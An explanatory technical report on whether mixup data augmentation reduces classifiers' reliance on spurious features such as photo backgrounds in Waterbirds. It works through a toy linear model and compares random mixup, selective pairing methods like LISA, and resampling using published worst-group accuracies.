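# Mixup against spurious features, and the choice of the mixing coefficient

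## Spurious features, subpopulations and what mixup does

Mixup trains a neural network classifier on blends of examples. With photographs, the network receives a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of two images and the same weighted average of their labels. The method was introduced in 2017 to improve accuracy in general. Later work used it to try to make classifiers rely less on spurious features.

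A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The usual example is the background of a photograph. A core feature, such as the shape of the bird in the photograph, determines the label. A classifier that relies on the background can score very well in testing and then fail on pictures with unusual backgrounds. It is hard to establish whether mixup fixes this problem, and with what settings, even though the method is simple.

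### How a classifier comes to use the background

Most of the research on this problem uses one artificial dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl carry the label "waterbird" and all other species the label "landbird". The backgrounds are ocean or lake on one side, bamboo or broadleaf forest on the other. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, which gives four combinations of very unequal size:

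| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The total of 4,795 and the count of 56 come from Sagawa and colleagues. The count of 3,498 comes from *Change is Hard*, a large benchmark study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023). The two middle counts are calculated from the total and the 95% split.

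A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for forest is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On forest backgrounds alone it is right 98.4% of the time. For a network with no prior training on wading birds, this rule is probably easier to learn than the difference between a gull and a crow.

Ordinary training gives the network little reason to look for a better one. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters θ of the network f that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

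minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image has weight 1/n, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have 1.2% of the total weight in the training loss. In *UMIX*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2022) argue that ERM does poorly on rare subpopulations because it ignores which subpopulation an example belongs to, so the common ones dominate.

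Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, a standard image network, show the process at different stages. When they stopped training after a few passes through the data, the ERM network scored 93.8% on average on test images and 6.7% on its worst combination. The background rule alone would score about 95% and 0%, so the network was close to that rule at this point. When they trained it to convergence, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but it reached only 60.0% on its worst combination in new images. Much of what the network had learned about the exceptions did not carry over to other birds in the same situation. Memorising the 56 pictures one by one would produce this pattern, and a network of this size can easily do that.

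A stronger penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, did not make the ERM network rely more on the birds either. Its accuracy on the worst combination fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while its average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two labels and two backgrounds. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. They are rare in the training data, and their backgrounds usually appear with the other label.

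Subpopulation shift means that the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. If P_g is the distribution of examples within group g, the training data follow the mixture Σ p_g P_g and the test data follow Σ q_g P_g. Since q is not known in advance, one cautious approach is to prepare for the worst q. The expected loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The standard score in this literature is therefore worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the test accuracies computed separately for each group.

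Average accuracy hides worst-group accuracy almost completely when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose a classifier gets every image right in the two majority groups of Waterbirds and half of the images right in the two minority groups, which is chance level. Its average accuracy is 97.5% when the groups are weighted as in the training data. The converged ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

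Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, because Sagawa and colleagues wanted enough images in the rare groups to measure accuracy on them properly. They then reweighted the average to the training proportions. The imaginary classifier above would score 97.5% with this reweighting and 75% without it. Yang and colleagues define average accuracy as plain accuracy over all samples, so two papers can report quite different averages for much the same classifier, although the weighting does not affect worst-group accuracy.

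A low worst-group score does not by itself prove that a network relies on the background. Yang and colleagues distinguish several kinds of shift, including a spurious correlation between feature and label, a shortage of one value of the feature, and a shortage of one label, and they find all of these in Waterbirds. Only 23% of its training images show waterbirds, which could bias a network towards "landbird" in general. Such a network would also do badly on waterbirds on land, and a method that corrected only this bias would raise the score.

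### The other datasets

Coloured MNIST, the simplest of these datasets, consists of handwritten digits coloured green or red, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a training set in which the colour matches the class in 80% of the images. In its tests, ERM had an accuracy of 0.0% on the worst group and 27.8% on average. This average is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the link between colour and class is reversed in most of the test images.

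CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender: of 162,770 training images only 1,387 show blond men. ERM reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. (One table in Yao and colleagues has hair colour and gender the other way round, probably by a slip.)

CivilComments is one of the two text datasets. The task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. Yao and colleagues measured ERM's accuracy at 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

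MultiNLI, or MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the contradictions with words such as "never" and "nothing", so negation became a spurious sign of contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), is a separate test set for a different shortcut in networks trained on MNLI. A network will fail on it if it predicts entailment whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first.

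The version of MetaShift discussed here is a set of photographs of cats and dogs, with the cats mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. It is a milder case than Waterbirds, with 196 of 2,276 training images in the smallest group. Yao and colleagues tested on backgrounds that do not occur in training, so their MetaShift results are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues.

### What mixup does

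Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, defined the method with two formulas. Take two training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), where each label is a list of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Choose a number λ between 0 and 1, the mixing coefficient, and train on

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1−λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1−λ)yⱼ

in place of the originals. λ is the share of the first example.

Mixup can be illustrated with two four-pixel images, in which the first two pixels are background, the last two are bird, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Image A, a waterbird on dark water, is (0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5) with label (1, 0). Image B, a landbird in bright forest, is (0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3) with label (0, 1). With λ = 0.7, each background pixel of the mixture becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the bird pixels become 0.66 and 0.44. The mixed image is therefore (0.38, 0.38, 0.66, 0.44), and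 its label is (0.7, 0.3). With real photographs, the result looks like a double exposure.

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives class k the probability p_k, the loss is −Σ y_k log p_k, which for an ordinary label is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The label enters this formula linearly, so the loss on a mixed example splits into two ordinary losses:

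ℓ(f(x̃), ỹ) = λ ℓ(f(x̃), yᵢ) + (1−λ) ℓ(f(x̃), yⱼ)

Both terms use the prediction for the same mixed image, once against the first label and once against the second. Han and colleagues later modified this form by giving the two terms different weights. Suppose the network gives the mixture of A and B a probability of 0.6 for "waterbird". The loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 0.916 = 0.632. The lowest possible value is 0.611, at a probability of exactly 0.7. A network that put 0.99 on "waterbird" would have a loss of 1.389, even though A supplies most of the image. Training therefore favours predictions that move in proportion to the mixture, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as pushing the network towards linear behaviour between training examples. This changes which solution the training aims at. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026)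 gives an example with a single-feature logistic model, where the ERM solution no longer minimises the mixup loss.

λ is random. Zhang and colleagues draw it from Beta(α, α), a distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 that is symmetric about 1/2, so neither of the two examples has an advantage on average. The parameter α sets the shape. When α is small, most draws fall close to 0 or 1, and a typical mixture is one photograph with a faint trace of another. At α = 1 every value is equally likely. When α is large the draws crowd around 1/2 and nearly every mixture is an even blend. As α approaches 0 the mixing disappears and ERM remains.

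Mixup takes a few lines of code. The program takes a batch of examples, shuffles a copy of it, draws one λ and uses it to average the two batches. This version, called random mixup, pairs examples at random, without regard to their labels or backgrounds.

### From general accuracy to spurious features

Zhang and colleagues (2017) wanted networks to memorise less and to be less sensitive to small adversarial changes to the input. Their paper does not address backgrounds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, mixup cut the test error of one network from 5.6% to 4.2%. When half of the training labels were replaced by random ones, it cut the test error at the end of training from 44.6% to 12.7%. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) still presents mixup mainly as a remedy for overfitting when labelled data are scarce.

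In 2017, Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing only images of the same class, and mixup's gain disappeared. The error on CIFAR-10 was 5.2%, about the same as the best ERM result in that comparison, against 4.2% with random partners. Five years later, Yao and colleagues still chose pairs with the same label as one of the two kinds that their method, LISA, mixes. The other kind has the same background and different labels. LISA has a different purpose, though, and in 2017 nobody had asked how same-class mixing affects a minority group.

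The claim examined here, which motivates this later use, is that mixing weakens the link between background and label. The argument is that if a waterbird on water is mixed with a waterbird on land, the label is still "waterbird" but the background is half lake and half forest and no longer predicts the label, so the network has to use the bird. Yao and colleagues make this claim for pairs chosen in this way, and they warn that random mixup may not remove the correlation. The four-pixel example above, a typical random pair, gives some reason for the warning, because its background is 70% water and its label is 70% "waterbird", so a network could still predict the label from the background.

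## What mixing does to the link between background and label

In a model small enough to solve by hand, whether mixing weakens the link between background and label depends on how partners are chosen. Random partners leave the link exactly as strong as before, for every α. Partners that share the label but differ in background remove it, as do partners that share the background but differ in label. The model and arithmetic are original to this report, and any paper that reached the same result is named beside that result.

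### Random pairs

Let y be the label, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. Half the birds belong to each class, and in 95% of the photographs the background matches the bird, so that a = y. Both numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The real Waterbirds training set has unequal classes, and Yao and colleagues calculated a slightly lower value for it, 0.867. (They used Cramér's V, which for two labels and two backgrounds equals the size of the ordinary correlation.)

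Random mixup takes two photographs independently and produces

ã = λaᵢ + (1−λ)aⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1−λ)yⱼ

For a given λ, the variance of ã is λ² + (1−λ)². The variance of ỹ is the same, and the covariance of the two is 0.90 times as large. Averaging over λ from Beta(α, α) turns the common factor into

s = E[λ² + (1−λ)²] = (α+1)/(2α+1)

This factor is close to 1 when α is small and approaches 1/2 when α is large. It cancels in the correlation, which is 0.90s / √(s·s) = 0.90. The correlation is the same if λ is drawn from a distribution other than the Beta, as long as the draw doesn't depend on which photographs are in the pair.

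This is because most random pairs contain no exception to the rule. Both backgrounds match their birds in about 90% of pairs (0.95²), as in the four-pixel example, and in these pairs the mixed label equals the mixed background at every λ. Another 9.5% of pairs contain one exception, and 0.25% contain two. Mixing neither helps nor hurts non-linear rules, because the best guess of the label from the background is 0.9a on ordinary photographs and 0.9ã on mixed ones.

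### A linear classifier under random mixup

How much a classifier uses the background also depends on how well it can detect the bird. Let the core feature c = y + ε represent the bird, where y is the label and ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between c and the label is then only 0.71, lower than the background's. A linear least-squares fit predicts y as w_a·a + w_c·c + b, with the two weights and the intercept b set to minimize the average squared error.

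On unmixed photographs, the solution is w_a = 0.756, w_c = 0.160 and b = 0. For a waterbird on land, the background contributes −0.756 to the prediction and the bird contributes +0.160 on average. The fit therefore classifies nearly every waterbird on land as a landbird, although it is right on 95% of all photographs.

Random mixup leaves these weights where they are. Let r be the error on one photograph, r = y − w_a·a − w_c·c − b. The error on a mixture is λrᵢ + (1−λ)rⱼ, because the prediction is linear and the two shares add up to 1. The average squared errors are therefore

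unmixed: Var(r) + (mean of r)²

mixed: s·Var(r) + (mean of r)²

The intercept can always bring the mean error to zero. The remaining term is the same variance in both cases, multiplied by the constant s in one of them, so the same weights minimise both. Without an intercept, the minimising weights can differ, because the fit may have to accept a larger mean error to get a smaller variance, and s changes how much the variance counts relative to the mean error.

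Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved the result for any number of features and outputs. The constant in their formula counts one term twice, but this doesn't move the minimum. Yao and colleagues found the same cancellation in a model with normally distributed features, and concluded that random mixup and ERM have the same worst-group error with unlimited training data.

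With a ridge penalty, which adds κ(w_a² + w_c²) to the average squared error to keep the weights small, the solution depends on λ, though only slightly. Mixing multiplies the error term by s but doesn't change the penalty, so random mixup with penalty κ has the same solution as ordinary training with penalty κ/s, which lies between κ and 2κ. With κ = 0.1, the fit classifies 0.8% of waterbirds on land correctly without mixing and 2.0% with mixup at α = 1. Always mixing with λ = 1/2 would raise this to 3.8%. Increasing κ without mixing would give the same small gain.

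Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, studied ridge regression with more features than examples and also found that mixing acts through the penalty. They added a mixed example to the training data instead of replacing the originals. The mixed example combines two examples already present, so it adds no new information, but it shrinks the data relative to the penalty. In their setting this reduced the estimation error. Their shrinkage factor for a mixing coefficient λ is (1−2λ)², whereas independent draws give λ² + (1−λ)², but the direction of the effect is the same. Their model has no spurious feature, so the smaller estimation error does not imply less use of the background.

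### Pairs that remove the correlation

A same-label pair is, for example, a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. Their mixture has label +1 for any λ. Its background is λ·(+1) + (1−λ)·(−1) = 2λ−1, which is +0.4 at λ = 0.7 and −0.4 at λ = 0.3. These two values of λ are equally likely under a symmetric distribution, so the mixed background is closer to land as often as to water. The same holds for landbirds.

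In general, the mixed background is (2λ−1)aᵢ and the label stays yᵢ. Their covariance is 0.90 × E[2λ−1], which is zero when λ has mean 1/2. A distribution with a different mean would leave part of the link in place. If λ follows Beta(α, α), 2λ−1 is symmetric about zero, so the mixed background has the same distribution for waterbirds and landbirds. This is stronger than zero correlation, because no rule, linear or not, can predict the label from the mixed background.

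The least-squares fit then gives the background a weight of zero and uses only the bird. It classifies 84% of photographs correctly in each of the four groups, because noise reverses the sign of c in the other 16%. Average accuracy on data with the training proportions falls from 95% to 84%, because the background was the better predictor on those data.

Mixing within a class weakens the link between background and label only if the two backgrounds in a pair differ. If partners are chosen at random within the class, most waterbirds on water are mixed with other waterbirds on water, and the few on land are usually mixed with those on water too. The correlation between background and label can then rise, as it does from 0.90 to 0.93 at α = 1.

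Same-background pairs instead keep the background fixed while the label varies with λ, so only the birds can explain the change in label. For example, a waterbird on land mixed with a landbird on land has background −1 at every λ and label (2λ−1)yᵢ. The covariance of label and background is again 0.90 × E[2λ−1] = 0.

So among symmetric distributions, α does not affect the correlation in any of the three schemes. It does change the spread of the mixed values. The mixed background in same-label pairs and the mixed label in same-background pairs both have the variance of 2λ−1, which is 1/(2α+1). Yao and colleagues' covariance formula for same-label pairs includes the corresponding term, the variance of λ times the squared difference between the two backgrounds.

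| α | Variance left after random mixing, (α+1)/(2α+1) | Spread in selected pairs, 1/(2α+1) | Square root of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.529 | 0.059 | 0.24 |

At α = 0.2, a typical same-label mixture has a background close to pure water or pure land. At α = 8, the typical background value is ±0.24, and nearly every mixture is about half water and half land. With unlimited data, a linear fit gives the background zero weight in both cases. With limited data, the small spread of backgrounds at α = 8 is a disadvantage, because the training images provide little evidence about how to treat a strong background, and every test photograph has one. If every mixture were exactly even, the mixed background would be constant, and without a penalty its least-squares weight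 could take any value.

For same-background pairs, a large α reduces the signal from the birds, because the mixed labels cluster near "half waterbird, half landbird" while much of the noise in c remains. The weight on the bird falls from 0.45 at α = 0.2 to 0.10 at α = 8. The smaller weight does not harm classification in the toy model, which depends only on the sign of the prediction, but a network trained on a few thousand photographs would have less to learn from. Both effects favour a smaller α. However, they concern the amount of evidence in the mixtures, and a real network may benefit from stronger blending in ways that the toy model does not capture.

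### When α approaches zero

As α approaches 0, λ becomes either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each mixture is one of the two photographs, unchanged. With random partners, this is ordinary training. With same-label partners, it is resampling, because the network receives the original photograph half of the time and the same kind of bird on the other background the other half. Each kind of bird therefore appears equally often on water and on land, which reduces the correlation between background and label to zero without any blending.

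The same calculation with the Waterbirds counts gives these shares:

| Group | Training set | Same-label pairs | Same-background pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 11.6% | 37.1% |

Mixing same-label pairs equalises the backgrounds within each class but leaves the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds unchanged. Mixing same-background pairs equalises the labels within each background, which also corrects the shortage of waterbirds, and leaves the ratio of land to water backgrounds unchanged.

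The shares in the table hold for every symmetric distribution of λ, if each photograph counts in proportion to its weight in the blend. A larger α changes only how the rare photographs appear. With α near 0 they appear whole, and with α = 8 each makes up roughly half of many blends.

This limit makes it hard to credit any success of selective mixup to the blending itself. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) argue in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* that choosing the pairs changes the training distribution, independently of mixing. For example, mixing across two classes makes the classes equally frequent, as in the last column of the table. In their experiments, this implicit resampling explained much of the improvement reported in earlier work. The toy model supports their argument with respect to the correlation, which reaches zero in the limit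 with no blending.

### How often the rare photographs appear

The choice of partners also determines how often a network trains on the 56 waterbirds on land. In random mixup, a pair contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 56/4,795)², or about 2.3%. Same-label mixing pairs every waterbird on water with a waterbird on land, and each waterbird on land is itself the first member of a pair, so 1,113 of 4,795 pairs, or about 23%, contain one. Same-background mixing pairs each of the 3,498 landbirds on land with one of the 56, which are again first members themselves, and the share rises to 74%.

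In one pass of 4,795 pairs, each of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land appears about twice under random mixup, about 20 times in same-label pairs and about 63 times in same-background pairs. These counts follow the pseudocode of Yao and colleagues, which draws the first photograph from the training set without rebalancing it, then selects a partner for it. Their appendix describes a different procedure for datasets such as Waterbirds, with one batch from each group at every step. If the batches are equal in size, about half of all pairs contain a waterbird on land under either kind of pairing. For same-label pairs, that is about twice the share under the pseudocode, a difference that matters when reproducing the method or comparing it with resampling at the same rate.

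Showing the network these 56 photographs ten times as often puts more weight on classifying them correctly, but it adds no new photographs. Blending does create new combinations, since each of the 56 can be blended with any of 1,057 waterbirds on water at many values of λ. Experiments are needed to determine whether that variety helps more than plain repetition.

### What the toy model leaves out

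The least-squares argument does not carry over to cross-entropy. Ordinary training of a logistic classifier that uses only the background sets the probability of "waterbird" to 95% on water and 5% on land. The logistic curve through these points gives 81% for a background of +0.5, but random mixtures with that background have an average label of only 72.5% "waterbird". The curve cannot fit both the pure and the mixed backgrounds, so mixing changes the solution, consistent with the single-feature example in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. The flatter curve makes predictions less confident but does not by itself move weight from the background to the bird. Some theorems for cross-entropy treat the background and the bird together.

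Networks are also not linear. Carratino and colleagues approximated the effect of random mixup on a non-linear model by adding several terms to the loss. One of them penalises the network when its response to small input changes departs from that of a linear least-squares fit to the data, which they describe as a bias towards a good linear model. But a linear model that is good on average can be bad for a minority group. In the toy model, the fit that is good on average has weights of 0.756 on the background and 0.160 on the bird, so this term would push a network towards relying on the background. The approximation holds for small perturbations, and blending two photographs in equal parts is a large one. Still, Carratino and colleagues found that training a small network on the approximate loss closely followed real mixup on CIFAR-10, once they dropped a term that made training unstable.

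A blend of a real lake and forest shows both scenes, and a network can detect each, whereas the toy model's +1 and −1 cancel. Detecting both scenes gives no general clue to the label in same-label pairs, since waterbirds and landbirds both come with one lake and one forest. But the 56 forest scenes behind the waterbirds on land recur in 23% of the pairs, always with the label "waterbird". A network could learn to recognise those scenes through the blend and then rely less on the bird. The toy model cannot represent this memorising because it has only one number for the background.

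The network also trains on blends but then has to classify single photographs, which have more contrast. *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) proves that a weighted sum of two images cannot preserve both the mean and the variance of the originals. Weights of 1/√2 each, for example, preserve the variance but multiply the mean by √2. Lee, Im and Kim (2025), in *A Generalized Theory of Mixup for Structure-Preserving Synthetic Data*, also found that mixup distorts the variance, and they proposed a more flexible weighting that preserves variances and covariances under certain conditions. In the toy model, such a correction would not change the correlation for random pairs, which is 0.90 before and after.

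Carratino and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch at test time by shrinking each test image towards the average training image and scaling the output back up. With α = 0.5, this raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 77.7% to 77.8%, but lowered it on artificially corrupted versions of them from 47.6% to 47.2%. They did not measure accuracy by group, but the corrupted images are perhaps the closer comparison for unusual backgrounds.

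Yao and colleagues measured how much the outputs of trained networks depend on the background in Waterbirds. A simple classifier could guess the background from the outputs in 95.0% of cases for ERM, 94.5% for random mixup and 90.3% for LISA. The LISA figure overstates the gap from the toy model's complete independence, because even outputs that identified the bird perfectly would help to guess the background as long as the two are correlated in the data. Their second measure avoids this problem by computing the divergence between outputs for different backgrounds within the same label. It was 1.888 for ERM, 2.912 for random mixup and 0.134 for LISA. The large drop for LISA fits the toy model's prediction for selected pairs, but LISA also changes how often each group appears, and the measurement cannot separate that effect from the effect of blending. For random mixup, the toy model predicts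 no change, but the divergence rose.

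## Choosing which examples to mix

A program needs to know the background and label of every training image to form the pairs that removed the correlation in the toy model. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are already known because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto them. For ordinary photographs, someone has to annotate the backgrounds or a program has to guess them. Most methods against spurious features assume the annotations are available. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need group labels.

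### Pairing with group labels

Yao and colleagues published the best-known procedure for this case in 2022. Their method, LISA, repeats these steps:

1. Draw one λ from Beta(2, 2).
2. Draw a batch of training images.
3. With probability p_sel, use same-label pairs for the whole batch. Otherwise use same-background pairs.
4. For each image, draw a random partner that makes a pair of the chosen kind.
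5. Blend images and labels with λ, and update the network on the blends alone.

They set p_sel to 0.5 on Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, and to 1.0 on CivilComments, where they mix only same-label pairs. They chose these values by cross-validation and explain them with rules of thumb. In their experience, same-label pairs help more when there are many backgrounds or the correlation is not very strong, and same-background pairs help when it is strong. The eight identities in CivilComments form 28 pairs, while two backgrounds form only one, so same-label mixing offers far more variety there.

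In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) partly checked the rule about strength by running LISA with each kind of pair separately. In their Coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own usual colour, and in their Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of object has its own usual kind of damage, such as blur. The correlation is stronger when fewer images have an unusual colour or kind of damage for their class. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent, not worst-group accuracy, and "same-feature" means the same colour or the same damage.

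| Images that break the rule | MNIST, same-label | MNIST, same-feature | CIFAR-10, same-label | CIFAR-10, same-feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.0 | 86.4 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| 2% | 78.3 | 79.7 | 45.8 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 67.1 | 73.0 | 38.6 | 34.2 |
| 0.5% | 49.0 | 52.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |

On Coloured MNIST, same-colour pairs overtake same-label pairs as the correlation gets stronger, although only the gap at 1% is well outside the noise. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, same-label pairs stay ahead throughout, but their lead shrinks from 5.8 to 3.7 points. The trend agrees with the rule of Yao and colleagues, and the point at which one kind of pair overtakes the other depends on the dataset.

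When the background is only weakly correlated with the label, it may not matter at all in choosing pairs. Yao and colleagues also tested LISA on images from new hospitals, later years and new laboratory batches. The source of these images had little to do with their labels, and same-label pairs worked best when chosen without regard to source.

### What the choice of partner added

The same paper compares LISA with random mixup and with in-group mixup, which blends only images that share both label and background. Both also appear with upweighting, which gives small groups more weight in training. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent, from three runs each:

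| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Random mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| In-group mixup | 24.0 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Random mixup, upweighted | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| In-group mixup, upweighted | 71.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 69.3 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA beats plain random mixup by 33 points on Waterbirds, but this gap overstates the benefit of selecting partners, because LISA also balances the groups by drawing a batch from each one at every step. Its lead over the better of the two upweighted forms of mixup is only 1.3 to 3.3 points, and the smallest lead, on CelebA, is about the size of the variation between runs. The comparison omits upweighting without mixing, which reached 88.0% on Waterbirds in another experiment in the paper, more than either upweighted form of mixup.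 This fits the finding of Teney and colleagues, repeated in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), that resampling often comes close to selective mixup.

Two results in the table do not fit the toy model. In-group mixup leaves the link between background and label unchanged, yet it raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, perhaps because blending makes the few minority images harder to memorise. Random mixup alone added 11 points on CivilComments, and adding upweighting gave no further gain there.

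Yao and colleagues found that random mixup did better than both LISA and ERM on data without a spurious correlation. Selective pairing therefore performs worse than random pairing when there is no such correlation to remove.

They also measured how much a network's outputs depend on the background on three more datasets. On Coloured MNIST, a simple classifier could guess the colour from the outputs in 82.9% of cases for ERM, 92.3% for random mixup and 58.4% for LISA. The divergence between outputs for different colours within one label was 6.29, 4.74 and 0.57 respectively. Random mixup made the colour easier to guess but lowered the divergence, whereas on Waterbirds it did the reverse, so these measures do not show whether random partners help or harm. LISA had the lowest values on both measures in all four datasets, though its advantage on MetaShift was slight, with a guessing accuracy of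 66.0% against 68.0% for ERM.

### The linear theory behind LISA

Yao and colleagues proved that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and random mixup in a linear model. In the bird example, the features of each group follow a normal distribution with its own mean and a common covariance matrix Σ. The shift in the mean from landbird to waterbird, Δ, is the same on both backgrounds, so the same linear weights, Σ⁻¹Δ, are best on both. The two classes are equally common, and so are the two backgrounds. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share m of the data, with m below 1/4. (Yao and colleagues call this share α, but in this report α is the parameter of the Beta distribution.) The classifier is fitted by least squares.

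Let δ be the shift in the features from a land to a water background. It follows from these assumptions that the average waterbird and the average landbird in the training data differ by

Δ̃ = Δ + (1 − 4m)δ

The second term is the spurious part. If all four groups were the same size, m would be 1/4 and this term would be zero even without mixing. The theorem does not compare LISA with equalizing the group sizes.

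There are two further conditions. The spurious part has to be large enough, which the theorem expresses through ξ, the correlation between Δ and Δ̃ measured with Σ⁻¹. It must satisfy

ξ < min{‖Δ̃‖/‖Δ‖, 1} − Cm

for a "large enough constant" C, whose value the authors do not give. The classes must also not lie too far apart:

‖Δ̃‖ ≤ √(2E[λ²] / max{3Var(λ), 1/4})

With λ from Beta(2, 2), E[λ²] is 0.3 and Var(λ) is 0.05, so the limit is √2.4, or about 1.55 standard deviations. At that limit, if the minority groups are small, even the best linear rule classifies only about 78% of the majority examples correctly. ERM classifies 97% of Waterbirds examples correctly on average, so the theorem applies to data that are much harder to separate than Waterbirds.

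Under these conditions LISA's advantage holds for every p_sel, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing one. The advantage also holds only up to an error of order (p log n)/n + p/(mn), for p features and n examples. Since mn is the number of examples in a minority group, the guarantee needs far more minority examples than features, but Waterbirds has 56 images in its smallest group and the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. The theorem shows that selected pairs can work for the proposed reason, but it doesn't predict how well they work on photographs.

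### When the minority group itself changes

Worst-group accuracy on the standard datasets assumes that the minority images in the test set resemble those in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) dropped this assumption in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In their CelebA, the blond men wear glasses only in the test set, and in their Coloured MNIST, the minority digits are turned on their sides only in the test set.

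They compared LISA with Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which puts more weight on whichever groups have the highest loss. Their own method also trains on small worst-case changes to each example's features, and allows larger changes in smaller groups. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Coloured MNIST, changed | Waterbirds, changed | CelebA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 42.9 | 79.1 | 60.6 |
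| Group DRO | 65.9 | 91.7 | 59.8 |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | 71.8 | 93.7 | 72.1 |

Mixing an image of a duck with one of another bird never produces a gull, so LISA cannot supply the missing species. But Group DRO was trained on the same ducks and scored 12.6 points higher, which the paper doesn't explain. The Coloured MNIST scores for LISA and Group DRO varied by eight to ten points between runs, so Waterbirds is the clearest evidence that selective mixing can be the more fragile choice.

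These are new measurements, but for the unchanged datasets Jo and colleagues list the same LISA figures as the 2022 paper, down to the standard deviations, so they probably copied them. A recent table that includes LISA therefore doesn't necessarily confirm the 2022 results independently.

The experiment also revealed labeling errors in Waterbirds. Group DRO scored higher on the changed version than its usual 90.6% because three species in the original are mislabeled as waterbirds. With corrected labels, it reached 94.1% on the original groups, a gain of 3.5 points, which is larger than LISA's lead over upweighted mixup.

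### Guessing the minority from early errors

When the training set has no group labels, a program can use the network's own mistakes to choose examples. A network that learns the background rule first will misclassify waterbirds on land early in training. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a network for a limited number of passes (epochs), lists the training images it still misclassifies, and then trains again with those images repeated many times.

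*Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2021) keeps the list but mixes the images on it instead of repeating them. Each image on the list is mixed with an image of the same label that is not on the list, and the blend keeps that label. If the list were perfect, these pairs would be the same-label pairs of LISA.

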